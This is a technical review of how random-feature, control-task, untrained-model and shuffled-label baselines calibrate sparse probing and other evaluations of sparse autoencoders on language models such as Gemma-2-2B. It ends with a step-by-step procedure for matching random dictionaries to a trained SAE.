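| Gemma 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.722 | 0.900 | 0.829 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.736 | 0.701 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.795 |
| Llama 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.713 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.798 |
| Llama 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.682 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.766 |

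The best frozen SAE comes close to the trained one, especially with one latent. On layer 12 with JumpReLU, the difference is 0.002. But in all twelve comparisons, the best frozen SAE has a learned encoder. The SAE with a frozen encoder is further behind the trained one, by 0.05 to 0.12 with one latent and by 0.08 to 0.12 with five.

Picking the best of several baselines after seeing their scores also makes the baselines look slightly better than they are. The paper's abstract does this separately for each measure. Its sparse probing score of 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 on causal editing. (Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, while leaving others alone.) The abstract's causal editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores only 0.66 on sparse probing.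 So on layer 12, no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure.

### How many of the differences are significant

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE with three random seeds and tested whether the fully trained SAEs did better than the frozen ones. Each of the six settings had five frozen versions, because they drew the fixed directions for the frozen encoder and the frozen decoder in two ways, uniformly and from the activations' covariance. With one latent, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons.

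These 21 are very unevenly spread over the baselines:

| Baseline | Comparisons | Trained SAE significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 12 | 11 |
| Frozen decoder | 12 | 8 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 | 2 |

One of the frozen decoder's eight wins is against the Llama SAE that failed to train and scored 0.500. That win is uninformative, so excluding it gives a fairer total of 20 out of 29.

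With three seeds and scores that vary by about 0.03 from seed to seed, the test can detect only differences of about 0.05 or more, so the nine non-significant results don't rule out smaller differences. The one frozen encoder that wasn't significantly worse scored 0.053 lower than the trained SAE. That comparison was on Llama, where the trained SAE's score varied more than usual.

The paper does not report this test for five latents, but its means and standard deviations are enough to run it. The trained SAE is significantly better than the frozen encoder in all twelve cases. Five-latent sparse probing therefore distinguishes a trained encoder from a random one quite reliably, but it is much less reliable at distinguishing a normal SAE from one whose decoder could hardly learn.

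### A fully random SAE and a shuffled one

Chanin altered an existing SAE instead of training new ones. The original was a JumpReLU SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125.

For the random version, Chanin replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and gave all latents the same threshold, which he tuned on 20,000 tokens until the L0 was again about 125. The threshold is the only part of this SAE fitted to the model. For the shuffled version, he kept the trained encoder but permuted the decoder directions, so each latent adds another latent's direction.

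Both probing scores below use five latents. RAVEL is the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues also used.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.290 |
| Random, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder leaves both probing scores unchanged because the probe never uses the decoder. But it ruins causal editing, which uses the decoder to write the edited latents back into the model. A good sparse probing score therefore cannot support any claim about an SAE's decoder directions, which are what researchers usually mean when they say an SAE has found the model's features.

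The random SAE scores 0.114 lower on sparse probing and 0.136 lower on sae-probes. Both drops are more than ten times the variation between repeated evaluations of the same SAE. Chanin therefore concludes that both tests pass this check, but warns that someone could mistake a random projection scoring 0.744 for "a weak but meaningful SAE". Random directions carry some information about the label, so he isn't quite right to call the score a no-information floor.

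These figures are comparable only with one another. To save computing time, Chanin ran this experiment on three of the usual sparse probing datasets: biographies, Amazon reviews and news articles. The trained SAE scores 0.858 here and 0.871 in the full test. On sae-probes, it scores 0.881 here and 0.806 elsewhere in the paper, a larger difference in the opposite direction that the listed reductions don't explain. Comparing the random SAE's 0.745 with the trained SAE's 0.806 from the full test would make random features look much better than they are.

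It is also unclear how far 0.745 on sae-probes is above guessing, because that depends on the mix of labels in the 113 tasks.

### Why the two papers sound so different

The measurements agree well if we compare the same kind of SAE. With five latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, replacing a trained encoder with a random one lowered accuracy as follows:

| Experiment | Trained encoder | Random encoder | Difference |
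|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK | 0.849 | 0.731 | 0.118 |
| Chanin, sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.114 |

In both experiments, the probe makes about 1.8 times as many mistakes with random features. The results are consistent, but such close agreement is partly luck, since the dictionaries differ in size by a factor of 4.5 and the datasets also differ.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. When Korznikov and colleagues write that baselines match trained SAEs, they mostly cite frozen or soft-frozen decoders, which still have a learned encoder. The best frozen SAE scores 0.033 below the trained one when using one latent and averaging over the six settings, while the frozen encoder scores 0.086 below.

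The other measures follow the same pattern. On causal editing, the trained SAE scores 0.720, and the frozen encoder still reaches 0.641 because it has a learned decoder to write edits back. Chanin's random SAE has no learned part and scores 0.291. Both papers also tested how well a language model can describe what makes a latent fire and then use the description to predict where it fires. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7. Chanin's random SAE averaged 0.694, against 0.790 for the trained one.

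The number of latents in the probe matters less. Korznikov and colleagues report the one-latent scores in their abstract, while Chanin's table uses five latents. Using five latents instead of one increases the frozen encoder's average deficit from 0.086 to 0.100. The increase is larger on layer 12 with BatchTopK, from 0.083 to 0.118.

The papers also judge a gap by different standards. Korznikov and colleagues argue that if a metric reliably reflected learned features, trained SAEs should "strongly outperform" the baselines, and they stress how far the baselines score above 0.5. By that standard a gap of 0.11 is unimpressive, since random features keep about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Chanin asks whether the gap is larger than the benchmark's noise, and by that standard 0.11 is very large. Both assessments are correct, but the first is more relevant for judging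 whether 0.85 shows that the SAE has isolated a concept, because most of the score above chance doesn't require a trained SAE.

### A narrower conclusion in the revised paper

Korznikov and colleagues changed their conclusion after the first version. They ended the February 2026 abstract by saying that SAEs do not yet reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised version, they conclude that current evaluation metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and add that the results are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

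The headline scores for the frozen baselines are the same in both abstracts, but the description of a separate experiment with artificial data changed. In that experiment, the researchers built activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and checked how many of these directions an SAE recovered. The first abstract reported that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the directions while explaining 71 percent of the variance. The revised abstract, which Korznikov and colleagues presented at the ICML conference, limits this claim to three of the four SAE designs, which recovered 7 to 9 percent.

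The exception is TopK, a design that allows a fixed number of active latents on every input. It recovered 43 percent of the directions, and 99.9 percent in an easier version where all directions were equally common. It is therefore hard to generalize about SAEs, since one common design can recover nearly everything, at least in a simple case. But TopK had no such advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

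The revised conclusion is much better supported. If an SAE with random decoder directions scores nearly as well as a normal one, the score can't show that the normal SAE's decoder directions are right, though they may still be. The frozen decoder's good probing results may even count in favour of SAE training, since they suggest that an encoder can learn useful detectors with little help from the decoder.

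Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench, so his audit is partly a response from its developers. He cites but does not dispute the finding that random baselines match trained SAEs, and describes his own work as complementary. He proposes improving the benchmarks, mainly by using more datasets and training probes more carefully. He found sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he tested, although it too had trouble separating variants of the same SAE design. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to show whether a new design is an improvement, and instead offer a large set of artificial activations with known features.

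Reducing noise would not solve the problem of random features, however, because they could still get most of the points on a benchmark that gave exactly the same result every time. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.744 with a standard deviation of only 0.008.

### Picking trained latents at random

Picking latents at random from a trained SAE is a different test. Delisle and Tan found a gap in Gemma-2-2B between probes on 20 chosen latents and probes on 20 random ones, and the gap appears in all eight language models on which they trained these probes. Each random score is an average over five picks.

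| Latents in the probe | Average accuracy, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| 20 picked at random | 46–48% |
| 1 chosen using the labels | 56–63% |
| 20 chosen using the labels | 74–81% |

The averages cover four tasks, two with two classes, one with four and one with six, so uniform guessing would score about 35 percent. In every model, one well-chosen latent does better than 20 random ones. Removing the direction of greatest variance before training the SAE barely affects this, since 20 random latents then score 46 to 49 percent.

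The two kinds of baseline remove different parts of the procedure:

| | Features chosen using the labels | Features picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | Ordinary sparse probe | Delisle and Tan's baseline |
| Random directions | Random-feature baseline | Neither training nor choosing |

Delisle and Tan's baseline uses the trained dictionary without selecting latents for the task, so it measures how much selection matters. Unsurprisingly, it matters a great deal, because most latents respond to something unrelated to the task and are zero on most texts. The random-feature baseline instead selects from untrained directions, to measure how much the trained ones matter.

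A comparison with randomly picked latents can therefore make an SAE look far better than it is. Suppose a researcher reports 81 percent for chosen latents and 48 percent for random ones, and concludes that the SAE has isolated the concepts. Random directions chosen the same way as the latents might have scored 70 percent on the same tasks, but this comparison would not show that. Delisle and Tan do not draw the researcher's conclusion, because they use the random picks only as a reference point when comparing two ways to train an SAE.

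Random directions can do well even without being selected, provided they have no threshold. In the earlier illustration with 50 dimensions and a separation of 4, 20 random directions have a combined cosine of about $\sqrt{20/50} = 0.63$ with the class difference, which gives an accuracy of about 90 percent. Each direction captures a little of the class difference on every text, whereas a randomly picked latent is usually inactive. A baseline of 20 random directions and a baseline of 20 random latents could therefore differ by tens of percentage points, though both use 20 "random features".

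The same distinction applies outside probing. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* examines a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. The paper notes that tests of whether an SAE has recovered a concept often report the effect of changing a latent's value without a random latent for comparison. It therefore compares each latent, and each pair of latents, with random ones from the same SAE. This is a sensible control for whether a latent is special within its dictionary, but it can't show whether the dictionary is better than a random one.

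### Random baselines for other SAE scores

Two more papers apply random baselines to measures other than probing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trains SAEs in the usual way, but on language models with randomised weights. Across a wide range of Pythia model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights, these SAEs often scored similarly to SAEs from trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well a language model could explain their latents. A random network still receives real text, so its activations can reflect which words are present, and that may be enough for a latent to have a simple description. We can't infer from this result how well sparse probes would do on such a network.

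*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* asks whether SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same decoder directions. Some similarity is inevitable because each direction will have a fairly close neighbour in any other dictionary with thousands of directions, so the paper reports every similarity score next to the score for random dictionaries. For SAEs trained with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 percent of the random value.

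## When does success by random features mean that the task is badly designed?

If random features score as high on a task as learned ones, the comparison shows only that the score doesn't distinguish good features from bad ones. Suppose the best SAE latent and the best random direction each correctly classify 95 percent of the test biographies as nurse or not nurse. The activation must contain information that separates nurses from everyone else, because the random direction has no other source for it. The latent may also be an excellent nurse detector, since a roughly aligned direction already gets 95 percent on this test, which leaves little room to do better.

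Whether the task is badly designed depends on what researchers want from it. It works well for sorting biographies or for showing that the information is present, but it is a poor way to compare SAEs or to argue that the model has a nurse feature.

Tasks have to be judged individually, because benchmark averages can hide differences between them. Suppose trained and random features both score 0.95 on four of a benchmark's ten tasks, but score 0.80 and 0.60 respectively on the other six. The averages are 0.86 and 0.74, about the same as in Chanin's comparison of a trained and a random SAE. Dropping the four easy tasks would widen the gap from 0.12 to 0.20.

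A low score for random features doesn't prove that a task is well designed either. A single word may reveal the label, and if the activations vary little along the direction for that word, random directions will miss it. A latent for the word would then look like a latent for the concept, so it helps to know why random features do well or badly on a task.

### Surface cues

Suppose "patients" or "hospital" appears in 80 percent of the nurses' biographies and 10 percent of the others. A rule that looks for these words needs no language model, and it labels 85 percent of a balanced set of biographies correctly. Chanin's larger SAE for Gemma-2-2B averaged about the same accuracy with five latents.

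A bag-of-words baseline tests for this. It fits a logistic regression to the number of times each word occurs in each text, ignoring word order. Because it can use thousands of words, it has an unfair advantage over a sparse probe, so a better comparison limits it to the best one or five words, chosen by the same rule as the latents. If five words do about as well as five latents, vocabulary is enough to solve the task. Comparing nurses with physicians instead of with all other occupations would remove much of the hospital vocabulary as a cue.

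Text length can also predict the label. If nurses' biographies average 60 tokens and the others 80, both with a standard deviation of 20, a threshold at 70 tokens is right 69 percent of the time. Averaging activations over tokens may not remove this cue, because the start-of-text token often has an unusually large activation, which counts for more in the average of a short text. A probe trained only on length measures how well this cue predicts the label. In tasks about single tokens, the token's position can be a similar cue.

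### Unbalanced labels and low ceilings

Sometimes random features only appear to succeed. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested GPT-2 on whether two phrases in a text refer to the same thing. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, all three of their probes scored 78.33 percent, the same as always giving the more common answer. On the trained model, logistic regression reached 81.21 percent, less than three points more. A balanced test set or AUC would reveal that the random features' success is only apparent.

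A limit on the achievable score can also hide a real difference, and the limit need not be near 100 percent. Suppose a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, at random. A probe that is truly right on a share $a$ of the texts then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Label errors at a rate $e$ multiply any difference in accuracy between two probes by $1-2e$. With a quarter of the labels wrong, true accuracies of 98 and 86 percent become 74 and 68 percent. The gap has halved, although neither score looks close to a ceiling. Having several people relabel a sample of the texts gives a rough estimate of $e$.

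Researchers can also measure a method's ceiling by giving it the correct answers as input. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, studied whether BERT word vectors reveal the properties that people associate with a word, such as "bird" for "raven". On a dataset of 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, they predicted all of a noun's properties together and compared the ten highest-ranked ones with the true list. The F1 was 0.25. With the true lists as input, the same method reached only 0.27.

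A score of 0.25 is close to the most this method can achieve on these data, although a perfect score is 1. The main reason is probably that 67 percent of the properties each belong to only one noun. If that noun is in the test set, the training set contains no example of the property.

### Dominant concepts and large dictionaries

Random features also do well when the concept accounts for much of the variance in the activations, because most directions then overlap with it. For example, whether a text is in French or English probably affects nearly every token, while whether it is about a nurse affects fewer. When random features do well for this reason, the labels may still be good, and the trained latents may still match the concept exactly.

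Comparing layers is a useful check, since a concept can dominate at one layer and not at another. If trained latents do well at both layers and random features do well at only one, the task is still usable at the layer where random features don't do well. On SAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues found that moving from layer 12 to layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B raised the one-latent accuracy of SAEs with a frozen random encoder by about 0.07 to 0.08. Researchers can also calculate the effective dimension for the task directly.

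A large dictionary gives the selection step more chances to find a feature that happens to fit. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with different numbers of random features. In the earlier illustration with 50 dimensions and a separation of 4, a typical random direction classifies 61 percent of examples correctly. The best of 16 reaches about 72 percent, the best of 256 about 79, the best of 4,096 about 84 and the best of 65,536 about 87. If a handful of random features do nearly as well as thousands, the task is easy and the dictionary's size does not explain the score. If the score keeps rising, it matters that the trained and random dictionaries are the same size.

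### What each control replaces

Researchers have several other controls for probing, which are easy to confuse with the random-feature baseline. Each replaces a different part of the experiment:

| Control | What the researcher replaces | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | The learned dictionary | Do the learned directions matter? |
| Control task | The labels, with a random label for each word | How much can the probe memorise? |
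| Untrained model | The model's learned weights | How much comes from the input and the architecture? |
| Structured shuffle | The labels, keeping one regularity | How much does that regularity explain? |

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns the task from its own training data. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb.

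For the control task, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "run" might always be an adjective in the control task, though in the real task it may be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as in the real data so that the chance levels would be similar.

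No model can have learned this arbitrary assignment beforehand. A probe can learn it only by identifying the word from the activation and memorising its tag, and for words that never appeared in training it has to guess. Hewitt and Liang defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, using about 40,000 training sentences. All figures are percentages, or percentage points for selectivity:

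| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger networks can memorise nearly all the random tags. Their 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the model encodes part of speech nonlinearly. Limiting the linear probe to ten learned directions lowers its accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points and makes memorising harder.

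Dropout, the usual precaution against overfitting, randomly switches off part of the network during training. It made the probe with two hidden layers slightly less selective. A small hidden layer, fewer training sentences, and a penalty on large weights each worked better, but only at certain settings.

Predicting which word each word depends on grammatically was harder. For this task, the control rule attached every occurrence of a word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control, so its selectivity was negative. It was still more accurate on the real task than a simpler bilinear probe (89.0 percent). Hewitt and Liang accept that some syntactic information may require a nonlinear probe, so low selectivity isn't enough reason to reject one.

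The probes' mistakes suggest what the extra capacity does. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself, as in the red-triangle example.

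For text-level tasks, the random labels must be attached to something that appears in both the training and the test data, as words do. If every biography had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new biographies. A researcher could instead randomly assign "yes" or "no" to each of the 28 occupations. A dense probe might learn that grouping fairly well if the activations reveal the occupation, but one threshold on a single latent would fail on most such groupings. Sparse probes should therefore usually do badly on control tasks, even when random features do well on the real one, so a probe that passes this check still needs to be compared with a random-feature baseline.

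### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Li and colleagues object that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Their own probing method trains a sequence of artificial tokens to place before the text, and reads the answer from GPT-2's prediction of the next token. They compared it with two ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging and on a control task of Hewitt and Liang's kind:

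| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The two controls rank the probes in opposite ways. With random weights, prompting is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which accounts for 12.6 percent of the words, so prompting seems to learn the least by itself. But it also has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for logistic regression.

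Li and colleagues explain the contradiction by looking at the random tags alone. All three probes are much less accurate on these tags when GPT-2's weights are random than when they are trained, so accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe. The model was not trained on the random tags, but a probe can memorise them only if it can identify the word from the activations, and trained activations make that easier.

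This is a good objection to treating control accuracy as a property of the probe alone. It is a weaker objection to selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang define for a given type of probe on a given representation. They also use selectivity to argue that a word's identity is easier to read from some layers than from others. In practice, this favors comparing probes on the same activations and interpreting differences between models or layers partly as differences in how easily a probe can identify words.

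### Untrained models as a baseline

Researchers began using untrained networks as baselines in studies of how models encode sentences. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski et al., 2018) introduced ten probing tasks about simple linguistic properties and used them to compare three kinds of sentence encoder, trained in eight ways.

*No Training Required* (2019) tested random sentence encoders on the same tasks. They did best, and were very competitive with trained encoders, on tasks where the probe mostly had to notice certain words, such as identifying a sentence's tense or whether its subject was singular or plural. One of the encoders pooled random projections of the word vectors, so it ignored word order. On many of the other tasks, it fell well behind random networks that read the words in sequence, and often did no better than always guessing the most common answer.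 Comparing it with those networks works much like a bag-of-words baseline, since it separates tasks that depend on vocabulary from tasks that need word order.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found that untrained networks came close to trained ones on part-of-speech tagging. According to Hewitt and Liang's summary, the trained networks were clearly better once the probes had fewer training examples. A probe needs many examples to memorise a tag for each word, but fewer to pick up a general pattern that the model has already learned. Zhang and Bowman also found that probes could identify words most easily from untrained networks, so memorising could not explain the advantage of the trained ones.

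Reducing the training data is also a useful check for sparse probes, but the result is harder to interpret because, with few texts, the ranking step also gets worse at finding the best random direction. The gap may therefore grow for a reason unrelated to memorising.

Hewitt and Liang's results show why a strong untrained baseline doesn't mean that the trained model has learned nothing. They compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same trained word vectors. A probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.1 percent of words correctly on the untrained network and 97.0 percent on ELMo. But on random tags, it scored 95.5 percent on the untrained network and 88.2 percent on ELMo.

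If words are harder to identify in ELMo's second layer but the probe still predicts the real tags correctly, it is probably using something ELMo learned about context. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the same experiments, adds that the baseline measures what a probe could have achieved before training, not directly what the probe can learn by itself.

On a harder task, identifying grammatical dependencies, the probe's scores distinguished ELMo from the untrained network without a measure of selectivity. The bilinear probe scored 79.9 percent on the untrained network, 84.5 percent on ELMo's second layer and 89.7 percent on its first. Part-of-speech tagging was a poor test of what ELMo had learned about context mainly because the word itself usually reveals the tag.

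The choice of what to randomise also matters, because "untrained" can describe different baselines. Hewitt and Liang randomised ELMo but kept its trained word vectors, and random tags were easier to learn than with the trained layers. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and random tags became harder to learn. The word vectors may not fully explain the difference, because the studies also used different types of network and trained their probes differently.

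### SAEs on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs scored similarly on trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues randomised the models in three ways. One version used the weights from before any training. Another replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and a third did the same but kept the trained word vectors. They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, using a new random vector each time a token occurred.

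They scored a language model's descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while meaningless input gave scores near chance. The scores therefore probably depended on each word having a consistent vector. The randomised versions did relatively worse in the smallest models.

One possible explanation is that random layers preserve the sparse structure of their input. If an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

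$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change, but the same few are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small simulations a random network with such a step appeared to preserve the sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on language models.

The latents did differ, however. In the randomised models, latents at every depth typically fired on only one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they captured more abstract properties. The description score did not reflect this difference because a latent that fires only on the word "hospital" is easy to describe.

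Word detectors of this kind would probably do well on any probing task that depends on vocabulary. Heap and colleagues say their results don't show that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features of trained models. They mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, for example, depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so it can't be read from a single token. Properties like this are better tests of what a model has learned.

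### Shuffles that keep the structure of the data

Completely random labels can be too easy a control, because they remove every regularity in the data. If a researcher suspects one regularity, a better control shuffles the labels while preserving it.

Suppose again that women make up nine in ten of the nurses in the data and half of everyone else. The researcher can shuffle the labels separately among the women and among the men, which keeps the share of nurses in each group the same. Gender is then the only useful thing a probe can learn from the shuffled labels, and it gives an accuracy of 0.70. If a probe trained on the real labels scores 0.85, gender cannot explain all of its success.

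Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a shuffle of this kind to control for position. They had two language models solve questions step by step and saved the activation at each token of the written reasoning. They then told the model to answer the same question immediately, and replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with a saved one. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They then used a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.

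Activations from earlier in the reasoning tend to recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a token was. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two kinds of control label. In one, all activations at the same position had the same random label. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its success rate but the link to individual questions was broken. The table shows average AUCs over 25 tasks:

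| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The random labels show that the probe can detect position to some extent. But the shuffled labels show that position accounts for only a small part of the probe's success, because the real success rates vary too little with position. The shuffled control is also useful for individual tasks. On causal judgement questions, the probe for Qwen had an AUC of 0.524, only 0.042 above its shuffled control, so there is little evidence that it detected anything.

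The study of word properties by Herasimchyk and colleagues shows that such controls need checking too. They gave each noun as many properties as before but chose them at random. The F1 for predicting these random properties was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the real properties and 0.01 when they filled the whole table with random numbers. They conclude that even random properties are somewhat predictable if the table stays sparse.

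That result is puzzling. If an unseen noun's properties are drawn evenly from 2,526 possibilities, no method can predict them, and ten guesses for a noun with about 13 properties should give an average F1 of around 0.005. A score of 0.10 suggests that the shuffle kept something else, perhaps how common each property was, or that the test data wasn't fully separate from the training data. Always predicting the ten most common properties would have been a useful baseline.

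In another test, they replaced only the categories a noun belongs to, so a raven might become a fruit and a building instead of a bird and an animal. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Most of the list stayed correct, because nouns have 13.4 properties on average and a raven has only three such categories, so the small drop is less surprising than they suggest.

Herasimchyk and colleagues' most convincing example uses a different dataset, in which people rated words on 62 usable scales such as taste and brightness. They replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the scale's name. BERT's vectors predicted the order of these meaningless numbers almost as well as the order of the real ratings, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.74.

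In the version with length differences, all words of the same length have identical numbers, so the task requires very little information about each word. A different score, the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that the predictions preserved, better separated this version from the real ratings. The share was 56 percent with the real ratings, 30 percent with the length differences and 19 percent with random values. The problem was therefore at least partly in the original score, not only in the labels.

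### Tasks with known answers

Chanin avoided many of these problems by testing the benchmarks on artificial activations whose true features he knew. He used a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 features, each a random direction. About two thirds form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and the rest are independent. To make each activation, the program selects the active features, gives each a strength and adds up their directions, weighted by strength. Some features occur far more often than others, as concepts in language do.

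Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at each of seven L0 levels. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. He could measure an SAE's true quality directly by pairing its decoder directions with the true feature directions and averaging the cosine similarities.

He then wrote 92 sparse probing tasks. Some test whether one feature is active, and others test for a combination of two or three, since a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to "capital L or lowercase l" in the model. The classes are balanced, and there is no text to contain surface cues. Some tasks use only the rarer features, which he assumed the SAEs were not tracking. These tasks are negative controls. If a score rises with SAE quality even on them, it must be measuring something other than how well the SAEs track the features.

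The table shows how closely probing accuracy followed true quality, as a rank correlation. "Tracked" features are the 4,096 most frequent ones:

| Task | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tracked feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of tracked features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of tracked and untracked features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One untracked feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
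| Combination of untracked features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Sparse probing passes this test reasonably well. Its accuracy follows SAE quality on tracked features and much less on untracked ones. The negative correlations in the last row are a little awkward, since a perfect negative control would give zero. An SAE that matches the frequent features more closely may pick up less information about the others. Chanin only assumed which features each SAE would learn, so an SAE might still partly represent "untracked" features.

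The drop to 0.49 in the first row is due to saturation. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single tracked features, although their average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe that can combine 16 latents and choose its own threshold can detect one feature almost perfectly even if none of the latents matches it well. The task was fair, balanced and free of surface cues, but it was so easy that its scores could not be used to rank the SAEs. Tasks on combinations of features left more room for improvement, and on those the correlation was highest with 16 latents.

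Knowing the answers also revealed problems with two other SAEBench scores. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off the latents most important for one class harms the probe for that class more than the probes for related classes. At its standard setting, its correlation with SAE quality was −0.03 on tracked features and 0.42 on untracked ones, the opposite of what a valid score should show. Chanin also tested Spurious Correlation Removal on an ideal SAE built from the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

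Researchers can't build an ideal SAE for a real language model, but they can include negative controls, use harder combinations of concepts and check whether scores are bunched near the maximum. They also need to check real texts for surface cues, which artificial activations don't contain.

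## How should a random-feature baseline be used to calibrate probe results?

To find out how much of an SAE's probing score comes from its learned directions, a researcher should replace the directions and keep everything else the same. In practice, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before scoring the SAE, fix the tasks, the number of latents per probe, the selection rule and the rule for dropping tasks.
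2. Train a dense probe on each task to estimate the best achievable score.
3. Draw at least 19 random dictionaries that match the SAE, and check that each one works.
4. Select features and train probes in the same way for the SAE and for every random dictionary.
5. For each task, report the SAE's score, the mean and spread of the random scores, and the dense probe's score.

### What to match

A random dictionary in the running example is a complete set of 16,384 directions with thresholds. A mismatch with the SAE can make the baseline too strong or too weak:

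| What to match | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|
| Dictionary size | More random features give the selection step more chances |
| L0 | Random features without a threshold keep more information, so the baseline is too strong |
| Layer | A concept may dominate the activations at one layer and not at another |
| Tokens and pooling | A baseline that reads only the last token is too weak for an SAE probe that reads the whole text |
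| Selection rule | Random features picked without the labels are too weak |
| Regularisation | A penalty tuned for the SAE may not suit the random features |
| Training and test texts | With fewer texts, the selection step finds worse features |

Karvonen and colleagues include a PCA baseline in all their charts, and it illustrates the problem with L0. They computed the principal components of 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent. This reconstructs the activations perfectly, but its L0 is about the size of the activation vector, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. An SAE with an L0 of 38 differs from this baseline in both its directions and its sparsity, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters.

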